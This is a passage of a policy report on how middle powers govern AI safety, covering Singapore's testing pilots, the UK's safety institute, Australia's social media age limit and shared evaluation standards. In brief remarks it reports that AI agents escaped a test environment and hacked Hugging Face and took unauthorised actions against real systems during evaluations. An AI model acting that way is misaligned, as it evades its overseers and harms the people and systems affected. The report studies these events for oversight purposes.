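The bill concerns competition rather than AI safety, but its progress helps explain the delay to Brazil's AI bill, which was still waiting in the same house in late November. If fear of Washington were the main obstacle to technology laws in Brazil, the competition bill should have been the one to stall, because American officials had openly objected to it. Domestic disagreements over the AI bill are therefore a likelier explanation for its delay.

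### What China offers

China offers other countries membership in a new organisation and cheap AI models more than it offers them a law to copy. In July 2025 it proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization and published an action plan on global AI governance, which called for common technical standards through existing international bodies. The new organisation started work in July 2026 with 29 founding members, according to Brookings.

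Joining it is a poor guide to a country's AI rules. Kazakhstan is a member, but it has also signed the Pax Silica Declaration and passed an AI law with risk categories and bans like the EU's. It seems to be taking what it finds useful from all three lead regulators. The draft American letter would make that harder.

Chinese models probably have more influence than Chinese governance proposals. Several Chinese developers release the weights of near-frontier models, so anyone can download and run them at low cost. Brookings expects these models to remain important in many markets. A company that builds on one inherits many of the developer's choices about how the model behaves, including on politically sensitive subjects, even if the company's country has adopted no Chinese rules.

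Downloaded models benefit a middle power because no foreign government can switch them off, unlike the American models that disappeared in June 2026. But the same lack of outside control makes them less safe, since users can remove a model's safeguards and nobody can recall the copies. Rules that depend on a cooperative developer, such as the EU's code of practice, would do little about a copy running on a server in Lagos.

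### Strength in numbers, or tied to someone else's reversals?

Small countries have a good reason to take common positions. Canada gave up its digital tax within two days of an American threat, whereas the EU imposed large fines on Apple and Meta under its Digital Markets Act despite tariff threats. The EU can do this partly because its 27 members share one law and one market. Carrying out a threat against all of them would also be expensive for American importers and exporters.

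Brookings thinks Europe, Japan and South Korea could gain some of this strength together. They supply chipmaking machines, memory and materials that the American AI industry needs, and they could pool their spending on computing power and buy AI systems jointly. Brookings advises them to build enough capacity of their own that losing access to one supplier would not force them to give in, and it advises against threatening to withhold what they supply.

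The other reading is that a country that follows one leader is exposed when that leader changes its plans. Suppose a country had copied the EU's high-risk duties, including the original date of August 2026, and told its companies to follow the EU's technical standards. Those companies would have had to comply without any standards to follow, while their European competitors had another 16 months.

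US policy has been even less steady. In June 2026 Washington was collecting signatures for pro-growth regulation. By the end of September it had persuaded six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, to sign voluntary safety commitments that include independent audits (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). In November the Democrats won both chambers of Congress, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the EU hopes this will make a global agreement on AI easier. A government that loosened its rules in the summer to please Washington might soon face different US demands.

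These two readings are compatible, because middle powers could agree on their own common position and keep to it when Brussels or Washington changed course. Copying the AI Act doesn't give a country this protection unless the EU is prepared to defend it, which the EU has not promised to do.

### Should middle powers leave frontier developers alone?

The policy writer Anton Leicht doubts that middle powers can do much about how companies build frontier models. In *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World*, Leicht argues that these countries depend on US and Chinese export policies but still matter greatly for how AI affects people's lives. Leicht concludes that they should secure access to AI and find parts of their economies where using it gives them an advantage.

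Leicht, in *The Awareness Gap*, also warns that middle powers that see no place for themselves in an AI economy might try to slow AI down, for example by restricting exports of chipmaking machines or by passing regulations that reduce developers' revenue abroad. Developers would still have their home markets, but investors would probably put less money into new models. Leicht counts this among the dangers of middle powers falling behind, alongside dependence on China and economic collapse.

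This supports a division of labour in which middle powers govern how people use AI without trying to constrain the companies that build it. The June 2026 suspension is further evidence of dependence, because no middle power could have stopped it.

But Leicht warns about regulation that slows the spread of AI, and rules on use can slow it more than rules on developers. Requiring every hospital to audit its AI tools could delay adoption for years, while requiring a developer to share a safety report it has already written would hardly delay it. The argument is therefore stronger against bans and costly national tests than against all duties on developers.

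Rules on use also can't protect a country from an AI system that nobody there chose to use. In 2026 OpenAI agents acting outside their developer's control hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and other AI systems attacked computers in Europe. According to Uuk, by November the European Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. The Commission could ask because the AI Act puts duties on developers. Most middle powers have no such law, so they will learn the answers only if the Commission or the companies decide to share them.

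## Have smaller jurisdictions' own experiments been tested or taken up?

Middle powers have tried several approaches to AI safety that they did not take from the EU, the US or China. Other countries quickly took up one of them, the UK's AI safety institute, but nobody seems to have published an independent evaluation of whether it makes AI safer. Most of the others are new rules for testing AI, buying it or reporting problems with it. The best-measured experiment by a middle power is Australia's minimum age for social media, which isn't an AI safety policy. Other governments began to follow it before the first results were out.

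### The UK's AI safety institute

The UK's AI Safety Institute, set up in November 2023, is a government body that tests the most capable models and studies their risks, but it isn't a regulator. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) credits the first institutes, in the UK, the US and Japan, with moving from broad principles to structured tests, including "red-teaming", in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Developers let the British institute test models before release, although no law required them to.

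This access has become less unusual. Schwab and colleagues report that independent organisations such as METR and Apollo Research now test unreleased models too, though evaluators say their access is inconsistent and lasts days rather than weeks.

Other governments, such as Chile's, can use the institute's findings without repeating its tests. In July 2026, the institute and two developers published accounts of AI agents that had taken unauthorised action against real systems and people during tests. The institute counted 19 such events in ten evaluation runs.

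But the institute has no basis in legislation, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out. If a developer refuses to share an unreleased model, nobody has to tell Parliament or the public, so outsiders can't know which models the institute was unable to test. In September 2026 the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that a meeting with the institute, which it had requested in July, had gone unconfirmed for almost two months.

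To show that its tests make models safer, the institute could publish how many serious flaws it found before release, how many of those the developers fixed, and how many it missed that others found later. Comparing tested models fairly with untested ones would still be hard, because careful developers are probably more willing to volunteer their models. Those models might be safer even if the tests changed nothing.

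### How the institute spread and lost the word "safety"

In November 2024 the UK, the US, Japan, Australia, Canada, France, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore and the EU formed an international network of AI safety institutes. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, speaking for the British government, told Parliament in March 2026 that other countries had created institutes "in UK AISI's image". British ministers have an interest in saying so, and governments worried about the same models might have set up similar bodies anyway, but the institutes' shared name and design make some copying likely.

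An institute is also easy to copy because it places no duties on anyone. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) compared seven jurisdictions in February 2025 and found that five had an AI governance institute but only three had a system for registering models. Some proposals would adapt the British design to different needs. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) calls for an institute that would test models developed in Africa and study risks specific to the region.

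The original institutes have changed since other countries began to copy them. In February 2025 the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, wrote that the new name better reflected its focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. That June the US turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), the centre still tests models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, but it also has to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. The US member of the network is therefore supposed to resist some of the rules that other members' governments might base on their test results.

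The UK's change came first, so it didn't copy the American one. But it came less than a month after Trump returned to office, and British ministers may have been anticipating what the new administration would want.

In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, as the UK government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Canada has since renamed its institute the Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science institute. The repeated phrase shows that institutes copy each other's names, but it is harder to show that they also copy each other's tests.

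The network has survived these changes and met again in Seoul in 2026 with the same ten members, according to the AI Security Institute (2026). But a country that relies on the British or American institute can't assume that either still covers the risks it cares about. The British institute's testing software, Inspect, may be more durable, because it is free to use and would remain available even if ministers changed the institute's job again.

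### Singapore's testing pilots

Singapore has concentrated on products that companies build with AI models. Its voluntary testing framework, AI Verify, is one of the few government-made toolkits that name specific technical attacks to test for. In February 2025 the AI Verify Foundation, which runs the framework, began pairing companies that used generative AI with specialist testing firms. The foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes the results for 17 companies and 16 testers, from Singapore and eight other places.

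Testers rarely used standard test questions, except to check public-facing products for harmful content. They more often needed questions written for the particular product. Many used a second AI model to grade the answers because people couldn't check them all, but participants warned that this carried its own risks. A hospital elsewhere could learn a lot from these findings before buying its own AI system.

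The foundation's stated aims for the pilot were mainly to inform testing standards and help create a market for independent testing (AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Pilot*). It also published case studies, but it did not design the pilot to find out whether testing makes products safer. A trial that did so might send a randomly chosen 20 of 40 similar products to outside testers, then count the serious errors in all 40 over the next six months.

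Singapore turned the pilot into a continuing programme in July 2025. A product has to offer the organisers something new to learn, and each round of testing ends with a published report, according to the OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). The programme doesn't test the underlying models or give products regulatory approval.

Companies in the pilot had asked for a way to accredit testers, and in 2026 the AI Verify Foundation announced a scheme to recognise competent testers. Singapore seems to have learned from its own experiment, though it had already suggested accreditation in 2024.

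Foreign companies have joined Singapore's AI testing programme, but that doesn't mean foreign governments have adopted its methods. Those governments may not need to, because Singapore has linked its testing principles to American and international standards (Digital Watch's *Singapore opens global sandbox to test AI responsibly*).

From August 2025, Singapore's agencies also worked with Google, a frontier developer, to test AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. *AI Agents Sandbox*, a summary by the law firm Rajah & Tann, reports that the trial showed promising uses in public services, along with risks to oversight, cybersecurity and privacy. Google has a commercial interest in agents, so an independent repeat of the trial would be worthwhile.

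### Five experiments in buying, reporting and certifying

Five other countries have rules that differ from those of the lead regulators. Schwab and colleagues described what these rules require but did not measure their effects or check whether other governments copied them.

Japan uses government purchasing to set requirements for generative AI. Under a 2026 guideline, ministries buying these systems have to use check sheets that cover testing and conformity with the government's requirements. They verify a system before using it and again after a major update to the model. The repeat check is sensible because developers often change their models. The guideline isn't legally enforceable, but companies treat it as compulsory. It applies only to companies that sell to the government, and the official who receives the results can't order a developer to change its model. Japan could learn whether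 the second check is worthwhile by recording how often it finds faults the first one missed.

India has proposed a national database of AI incidents in which reporting would carry no threat of a penalty. A committee on AI in Indian finance also recommended a "tolerant, good-faith approach" to encourage companies to report. The EU, by contrast, backs its reporting duties with fines. If India builds the database, comparing the two systems could show which approach gets companies to report more, but comparing totals would be misleading. If India and another country each had 100 serious incidents, and companies reported 60 in India and 30 in the other, India would look twice as dangerous only because its companies reported more of them. Researchers could instead check how many incidents known from news or court records appear in each database. If 12 out of 20 were in India's, it would contain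 roughly 60% of all incidents, or somewhat less if companies are more likely to report incidents that are already public.

South Korea has experimented with what counts as reportable. Its 2026 guidelines for the financial sector tell companies to alert their supervisor immediately if an AI incident that could threaten the wider financial system has happened or may happen. Under the EU's code of practice, developers report a near miss to the AI Office only if they decide that it seriously undermines the case for considering the model safe. The South Korean approach gives companies less room to withhold bad news, but the guidelines are voluntary and set no deadline or penalty. They may also produce many false alarms. The supervisor could show whether they do by publishing how many warnings it received and how many came before a real incident.

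A binding 2025 resolution in Brazil requires audits of the impact assessments for court AI and gives courts 72 hours to report harmful events involving generative AI. The judiciary can then order corrections. Brazil has many courts doing similar work, so it could introduce a tool in some before others and compare the errors. But the reports go from one part of the state to another, so other countries will learn from them only if the judiciary publishes them.

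Dubai has the most explicit system of independent certification in the sample. It applies in the Dubai International Financial Centre, a business zone with its own laws, where the data protection commissioner accredits private bodies to certify AI systems. Researchers could compare certified systems with similar ones elsewhere in the Emirates, although companies that choose to operate in the zone may differ from those that don't. Kenya and Nigeria have bills under which a regulator would accredit AI auditors, but Schwab and colleagues describe that idea as borrowed from financial and standards regulation, so the bills aren't evidence that either country followed Dubai.

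### Australia's minimum age for social media

On 10 December 2025 Australia became the first country to bar children under 16 from having accounts on major social media platforms. The companies must take "reasonable steps" to keep these children off and can be fined up to A$49.5 million if they don't. Children and parents face no penalty.

In January 2026 Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, announced that platforms had removed access to about 4.7 million accounts in the first half of December (eSafety's *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia* (2026)). That figure measures what companies did and doesn't show how many children stayed off the platforms.

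eSafety had also planned a two-year evaluation with Stanford University's Social Media Lab. The evaluation surveyed more than 4,000 children and parents around the time the law took effect, and about 1,000 of them again in March and April 2026. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) and the accompanying announcement give the first results.

| | Baseline | Three months after the law |
|---|---|---|
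| Children aged 10 to 15 with an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Children who used social media, with or without an account | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Children who said most people their age used it | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Parents unaware that their child had recently used it | 23.3% | 33.3% |

The share of children with an account fell by about a fifth, while most children reported little or no change in their wellbeing. The survey suggests why the effects were small, since half of the children who still had accounts said the platform hadn't yet asked them to confirm their age. The early results are therefore better evidence of weak implementation than of whether keeping children off social media is good for them. In August 2026 the regulator said enforcement action was likely, but it had not yet gone to court for penalties (MLex (2026)).

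A survey before and after a law can't separate its effects from other changes in those months, such as the start of a new school year. Another study, published by the *British Medical Journal*, included older teenagers as a comparison. It surveyed more than 400 young social media users just before the law took effect and again three months later. According to eNCA's *Australia teen social media ban has little impact* (2026), use changed little among those aged 12 and 13, fell slightly at 14 and 15, and rose among those aged 16 and over. The researchers found too little evidence to conclude that the law had a large early effect. But use among the younger teenagers might also have risen without the law, in which case comparing their use before and after would understate its effect.

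Better enforcement may not improve mental health much either. Bilston, Brown and colleagues (2026) note in *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents* that large reviews have found only small associations between social media use and adolescents' mental health.

Other governments didn't wait for these results. By April 2026, Austria had announced a ban for younger children (Daily Sabah's *Australia to Europe*). Britain announced one for under-16s on 15 June, ten days before news of the *British Medical Journal* study (Associated Press' *Britain is banning children from using social media* (2026)). The French parliament approved a limit of 15 in July, according to UTS (2026). In February, as several countries prepared to follow Australia, a medical journal had called for evidence-based decisions (*Legislation on young people's social media use requires evidence-based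 decisions* (2026)).

Greece and Turkey adopted age limits of 15 in October, after the early results became public (Buza and Taha, 2026, *Global Digital Policy Roundup*). The two governments may have decided that Australia's problem was enforcement, or the results may not have influenced them.

Australia, a middle power, led and others followed, but the followers had hardly more evidence than the governments that copied the EU AI Act. They did choose different minimum ages, which suggests that they took the idea from Australia without copying its law. If France and Greece let 15-year-olds have accounts while Australia and Britain don't, researchers could use surveys with the same questions to compare 15-year-olds across the four countries.

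### Can a small state experiment on frontier models?

Leicht's doubts about how far middle powers can constrain frontier developers apply to experiments too. A government can't learn whether a safety duty works if the developer is free to ignore it. Canada has a voluntary code for AI companies, but a Canadian expert told Schwab and colleagues that it has little influence because major frontier developers haven't signed it. The British institute did get developers to cooperate, but the UK is a large market and a close security partner of the United States, and developers may be less willing to cooperate with a country like Chile.

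Australia's age limit shows that a middle power can make foreign technology companies act, since they removed millions of accounts and stayed in the country. But they could apply the limit in Australia alone, whereas an AI developer that had to retrain its model might prefer to withdraw it from the country.

Some experiments don't need a developer's consent. Anyone can download a model with public weights and test it, and a small institute can use Inspect to get started. The institute could also test other models through an ordinary paid account, though not before their release. A government can set conditions when it buys AI, and it can require its hospitals to report failures even if the developer doesn't cooperate. Banks need a licence, so a financial regulator can usually get them to test the AI they use.

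Regulators that rely on existing reporting rules often hear only about the kinds of harm those rules were written for. If a bank's chatbot gave a customer dangerous instructions without leaking data, interrupting a service or handling a suspicious payment, the bank might not have to report it.

Middle powers can therefore learn a lot about which tests find faults in hospital software, or whether companies report more when they don't fear a fine. They can learn much less about whether a duty to protect model weights prevents theft, or whether developers would really stop a dangerous training run. Evidence on those questions will have to come mainly from the United States, China and the EU.

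## Can governments coordinate without adopting identical rules?

In other fields, governments have kept different rules while sharing something else, such as a goal, a test or a procedure for making exceptions.

### Common goals, different methods

In 2008 Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin, two scholars of European government, described what they called experimentalist governance. Governments first agree on a broad goal and how to measure progress towards it. Each then pursues the goal in its own way, but has to report its results and let the others compare them with theirs. Finally, they revise the goal, the measures and their methods, and repeat the process.

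Tuna fishing in the eastern Pacific is a good example of governments coordinating without identical rules. Crews there set nets around dolphins to catch the tuna swimming beneath them, and in 1986 they killed about 130,000 dolphins. In 1992 the fishing countries agreed on a falling limit for the whole fleet and divided it among the vessels. Captains could choose how to free dolphins, while observers on board counted the deaths and a panel reviewed the counts. Deaths fell below 5,000 a year almost immediately. But the United States had banned tuna from fleets that killed too many dolphins, so the fishing countries had a strong reason to take part.

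The EU used the same cycle for employment policy from 1997, without any such threat. Member states agreed on guidelines, wrote national plans and reviewed each other's. Critics complained that many governments mostly relabelled policies they already had. The main weakness of the approach is that reporting easily becomes a formality if a government loses nothing by doing it badly.

### Is the EU AI Act experimentalist?

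Crum argues that the EU AI Act fits this model better than it fits the Brussels effect, but treats the two as points on a spectrum. Nobody knows how large many AI risks are or which rules reduce them, so governments have reason to watch each other. Crum also expects companies to adapt AI applications to each market more easily than they could adapt internet platforms, which makes a single worldwide standard less likely.

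The rest of the argument concerns the Act itself, which mostly sets out procedures and does little to specify exactly how safe a system must be. Companies usually assess their own high-risk systems, and standards bodies fill in the technical details. The Act also contains two strategies. National authorities supervise high-risk uses, while the EU's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. Crum thinks one of these strategies may eventually dominate.

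This argument is weakest for the parts of the Act that bind companies most directly. A company can't try a different method of complying with a ban, and Crum accepts that the bans are unusually specific and that other countries may well copy them. Developers of the most capable models must test them, though they have some choice about how. Crum expects fines only after a long exchange between the regulator and the company. That is plausible, but a possible fine of 3% of turnover puts a company under pressure that governments don't face when they compare approaches with each other.

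The Act requires the Commission to consider every year whether to change the lists of bans and high-risk uses, but it does much less to make anyone compare results. For example, no procedure requires officials in Brussels to check how South Korea's similar duties are working. The largest revision so far, the Omnibus, wasn't based on evidence about which duties had made people safer.

Weak enforcement can also look like experimentation to outsiders. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) relays a report that the AI Office had only about 40 people in its AI safety unit. When OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face in July, it was unclear what the EU could do, because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. In an experimentalist system, officials would report this gap to other governments before those governments copied it.

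Crum is therefore right that the Act leaves a lot open, but being open to change is only part of Sabel and Zeitlin's cycle. Middle powers could add some of the other parts themselves. For example, Brazil, South Korea and the EU could all publish how many people challenge an AI hiring decision each year and how many of them win.

### Permission to be different

Romano blamed the Basel rules for steering banks everywhere towards the same securities. *For Diversity in the International Regulation of Financial Institutions* proposes a formal procedure for countries to depart from those rules. A country would propose a departure, and other regulators would review it. If they approved it, they would monitor its effect on the global financial system and withdraw their approval if it made a crisis more likely.

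The Basel Committee has not adopted this procedure, but the EU has something similar for its members. A member state that wants to be stricter than a harmonised EU rule can ask the European Commission for permission. Denmark asked to keep its lower limits on nitrites, which prevent botulism in processed meat but can form substances that cause cancer. The Commission refused in 1999, and the EU's Court of Justice annulled that refusal in 2003. The Commission has since approved the Danish limits several times, for a few years at a time, while Denmark collected data.

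In 2023 the EU lowered its own nitrite limits, mainly because of a scientific review of the cancer risk. Denmark's experience was also useful evidence that meat producers could use less nitrite without causing outbreaks of botulism.

The Danish case also shows the weakness of this design. Regulators who wrote a common rule may be slow to admit that a different rule could be better. Reviewers also have to recognise dangerous departures from the common rule, and bank regulators before 2008 had trouble recognising danger even in their own rules.

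For AI, a procedure like Romano's makes most sense for a minimum standard on dangerous models, because a country that departs from it could put people elsewhere at risk. If a country wanted to replace testing before release with strict liability for developers, other countries could agree to a three-year trial. They would have to decide beforehand what would count as failure, and choose signs they could detect before a catastrophe.

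Denmark's permissions expired, so someone had to review the evidence again. Legislatures often renew laws with expiry dates, even though the dates are meant to have the same effect. Sixteen surveillance provisions of the US Patriot Act of 2001 were due to expire at the end of 2005, and Congress made 14 of them permanent. Texas has had more success with expiry dates for state agencies. A commission studies each agency before its expiry date, and the legislature has abolished dozens of them since the 1970s. An AI law with an expiry date would need a similar study, and the government would have to start collecting evidence as soon as the law took effect. If the date is too early, companies may wait for the law to expire instead of complying.

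### Accepting each other's approvals

Under mutual recognition, countries keep their own rules but accept products that meet one another's rules. The EU's version dates from 1979, when the Court of Justice ruled that Germany couldn't keep out a French blackcurrant liqueur just because it contained less alcohol than German law required.

Recognising other countries' approvals saves companies money, but it can let a dangerous product reach every country through the least careful one. The French company PIP sold breast implants across the EU with the help of a certificate from a German testing body. PIP had secretly filled many of them with industrial silicone, which French inspectors discovered only in 2010, after hundreds of thousands of women around the world had received its implants. Recognising every country's approval of AI models would create the same problem for weakest-link risks.

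Regulatory reliance reduces this problem, because each country still makes its own decision. The United States and the EU rely on each other's inspections of medicine factories. Their first agreement, in 1998, stalled because American officials had to be convinced that each member state's inspectors were good enough. A new agreement followed in 2017, and the Americans finished assessing the member states in 2019. Building enough trust took about two decades, and regulators have far more experience with medicine factories than with AI models.

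Under the AI Act, a testing body outside Europe can already certify some high-risk systems for the EU market if its country has an agreement with the EU. There is no certificate for general-purpose models, so governments would have to accept test reports instead.

### Measuring incidents in the same way

In February 2025 the OECD published a common framework for reporting AI incidents. Its 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory for anyone who uses the framework, cover details such as what happened, when, and how severe the harm was. Each government can still decide which incidents companies have to report, how quickly, and what happens if they don't.

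Medicine regulators adopted a similar idea after thalidomide. In 1968 ten countries began pooling their reports of suspected side effects through the World Health Organization, and more than 150 countries now take part. The combined reports can reveal a side effect too rare for any one country to notice. But doctors report only a fraction of the cases they see, and the reports don't show how many people took each medicine, so regulators can use them to detect possible side effects but not to measure how often those occur.

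AI incident data have the same weakness. Schwab and colleagues note that the AI Incident Database, a public collection, recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025. The number may have risen because AI became more dangerous, or because people used it more and journalists paid more attention. Even with a common reporting form, governments can't tell which explanation is right without some measure of how much people use AI.

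Governments have also been slow to agree on common terms. At a UN Security Council meeting in September 2026, the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio was still calling for a common definition of AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

### Can two countries get the same test result?

When governments agreed in 2024 to create the network of AI safety institutes, the UK government said it would build "complementarity and interoperability" between their technical work. The network has since run several joint tests to find out how hard this is.

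In the first exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same Meta model in November 2024 and found that seemingly small differences in test setup could change the result. A third exercise, in 2025, covered AI agents and focused on testing methods more than scores, including choices such as how many attempts an agent gets at a task.

Such choices can greatly change the reported results. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of breaking into a practice computer on each independent try. An institute that allows one attempt will report a 20% success rate, while one that allows ten will report 89%, because the chance of ten failures in a row is 0.8¹⁰, or 11%. Both numbers are correct, but a minister who saw only the first would be much less worried. Institutes can avoid this confusion by publishing their settings and agreeing on a few standard ones.

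Other differences between countries are real. In the second exercise, institutes used more than 6,000 translated prompts to test two models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu and Malay. Safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English, and AI graders also varied in reliability, so people still had to check the answers. If every country accepted a single English-language report, some risks to users in Kenya could go unmeasured.

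Governments can use the same evidence in a safety case and still add their own requirements. Lee and colleagues break safety cases into claims, evidence, and arguments that connect the two. A developer might claim that its model gives novices no substantial help with biological weapons. The argument could be that novices who use the model do no better than novices with a search engine, and the evidence would be a trial comparing the two groups. Lee and colleagues designed reusable templates for such arguments. Governments could share a template and a trial, then decide separately how much help counts as "substantial" and what extra tests to require in their own languages.

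Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the early 1990s, after the Piper Alpha explosion killed 167 people. But a careless safety case can miss serious dangers. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and 14 people died. An official review found that the people preparing its safety case had missed the danger, partly because they assumed the aircraft was already safe. A developer could fill in an AI template just as complacently, and 20 countries might then accept the result. Lee and colleagues add that an AI system's owner often can't control updates to the underlying model, so a safety case can go out of date without the owner changing anything.

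### One report, two thresholds

Suppose Country A requires a safety evaluation for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and Country B requires one only above 10²⁶. A developer sells two models in both countries, a large one trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and a smaller one trained with 5 × 10²⁵. Evaluating a model takes 10 months of staff time, and writing a report takes another 2.

If each country requires its own evaluation, the developer spends 24 months on the large model and 12 on the smaller one, which only Country A's rules cover. If Country B accepts Country A's report with a national supplement that takes a month to write, the large model takes 13 months, and the total falls from 36 months to 25.

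Suppose the evaluation finds that novices complete 20 of 100 dangerous laboratory-planning tasks with a search engine and 32 with the large model. The countries can still respond differently to the same result.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Models that need an evaluation | Both | The large one only |
| Extra tasks allowed before the developer must act | 10 | 15 |
| Result for the large model | 12 extra tasks | 12 extra tasks |
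| Decision | Stronger safeguards before sale | Sale allowed, with incident reports |
| Repeated testing | None | None |

The countries still disagree about which models to examine and how much risk to accept, but they no longer have to argue about whether their tests measured the same thing. Country B could also learn about the smaller model with little effort if its law required developers to hand over any safety report they had given to another regulator. The developer would probably object that the report was confidential, but confidentiality doesn't have to prevent sharing. The AI Act, for example, lets European authorities share confidential information with foreign regulators under agreements that protect it.

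Relying on one report makes it more likely that a danger is missed. If any single evaluation has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous capability, two independent ones would both miss it only 4% of the time, but countries that share one report still face the 20% chance. They could use some of the 11 months they saved to run a different kind of test, which would probably catch more than repeating the first one.

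### The Finnish–Norwegian call

On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which asks for shared standards of this kind for the most capable models. The leaders want companies to adopt safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release, with enough access for independent evaluators. They want governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to evaluations they can trust. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, help verify compliance, and bring states together when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds.

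The call created no institution and granted no powers. The institution it proposed would have no stated authority to stop a model's release or inspect a developer without permission. The leaders described testing as mandatory, but they addressed that request to companies and did not commit to passing laws requiring it.

Twenty countries and the European Commission signed the call at the start. The countries included Australia, Canada, Finland, Germany, Kenya, Norway, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026) put the number at 26 countries four days later. Kazakhstan, which has an AI law that includes bans, signed the same text as Singapore, which has no general AI law, and Australia, which had dropped its plan for one. They could all sign because the call did not change their national laws.

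The United States and China had not signed, and without them the proposed institution would have little access to the companies that matter most. The UK, France, Japan and India had not signed by 22 September either, although the British prime minister wanted to broker a global AI agreement during the UK's G20 presidency (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). Uuk reports that Washington opposes international regulation because it thinks regulation would hold back innovation. China is open to international oversight within the UN (The Irish Times, *Are global controls needed for AI?*, 2026), so its absence may be easier to overcome.

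In November, Britain, France, Japan, Finland, Norway and four other countries signed a more detailed text, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, also signed it. The signatories agreed to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format. They also saw value in classifying incidents in the same way, but they promised only to explore whether a new mechanism for cooperation would help.

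The signatories set no shared limits on risk, and CeSIA, a French AI safety group, objected that the declaration lacks enforcement, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Google, Meta, China and the United States did not sign. CeSIA's criticism is fair if the aim is to stop a dangerous release. Even without penalties, the declaration could still help make evidence comparable, because an institute that publishes in a standard format gains readers who can use its results. But companies have less reason to publish results that make them look bad.

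### Who writes the tests?

A country can write its own AI law and still be a follower if it accepts a test only because the British institute or the EU uses it. The choice of test can matter more than the law. For example, if the common test covers biological weapons but not election manipulation, governments that rely on it will know very little about the risk to elections, whatever their laws require.

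Developers have a good chance of shaping these tests. Hallas (2026), in *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI*, notes that the Finnish–Norwegian call echoes Anthropic's proposal for a global AI body. At the Security Council meeting, OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for common standards for measuring capabilities, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed international systems for evaluation and verification. Under the Paris Declaration, developers will help establish the common framework that governments use to evaluate their models. Developers know the models best, so governments would be foolish to exclude them. But a company benefits from a single test it helped design, and once it knows the questions, it can train its models to do well on them.

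Poorer countries have had much less influence. Schwab and colleagues note that 11 countries outside the Council of Europe helped negotiate its AI convention, none of them in Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia. Cameroon and Ghana joined the responsible committee as observers only in 2025, after the text was final. The network of institutes is somewhat more inclusive, since Kenya is a member and Singapore led the test in ten languages.

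Callander and Harstad's model supports harmonising only after countries have experimented. Common measures are partly an exception, because countries need them to compare the experiments. Governments can still keep these measures from becoming fixed too early, for example by taking turns leading the design of joint tests and by each keeping a few tests of its own that developers haven't seen.

Buying together would give smaller countries more say over what evidence developers must provide. Chatham House recommends that groups of middle powers harmonise their procurement standards to bargain with AI companies, but warns that they work best when members trust each other and can enforce their agreements. A group of health ministries could refuse to buy any model without test results in all of their languages, and would not need a treaty or permission from Washington or Brussels to do so.

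The signatories in Paris also agreed to create a public repository, which could include testing tools and protocols as well as results. Sharing the tests themselves would help more than sharing scores alone, because a tester in Nairobi could rewrite the questions without having to accept a definition of danger chosen in London.
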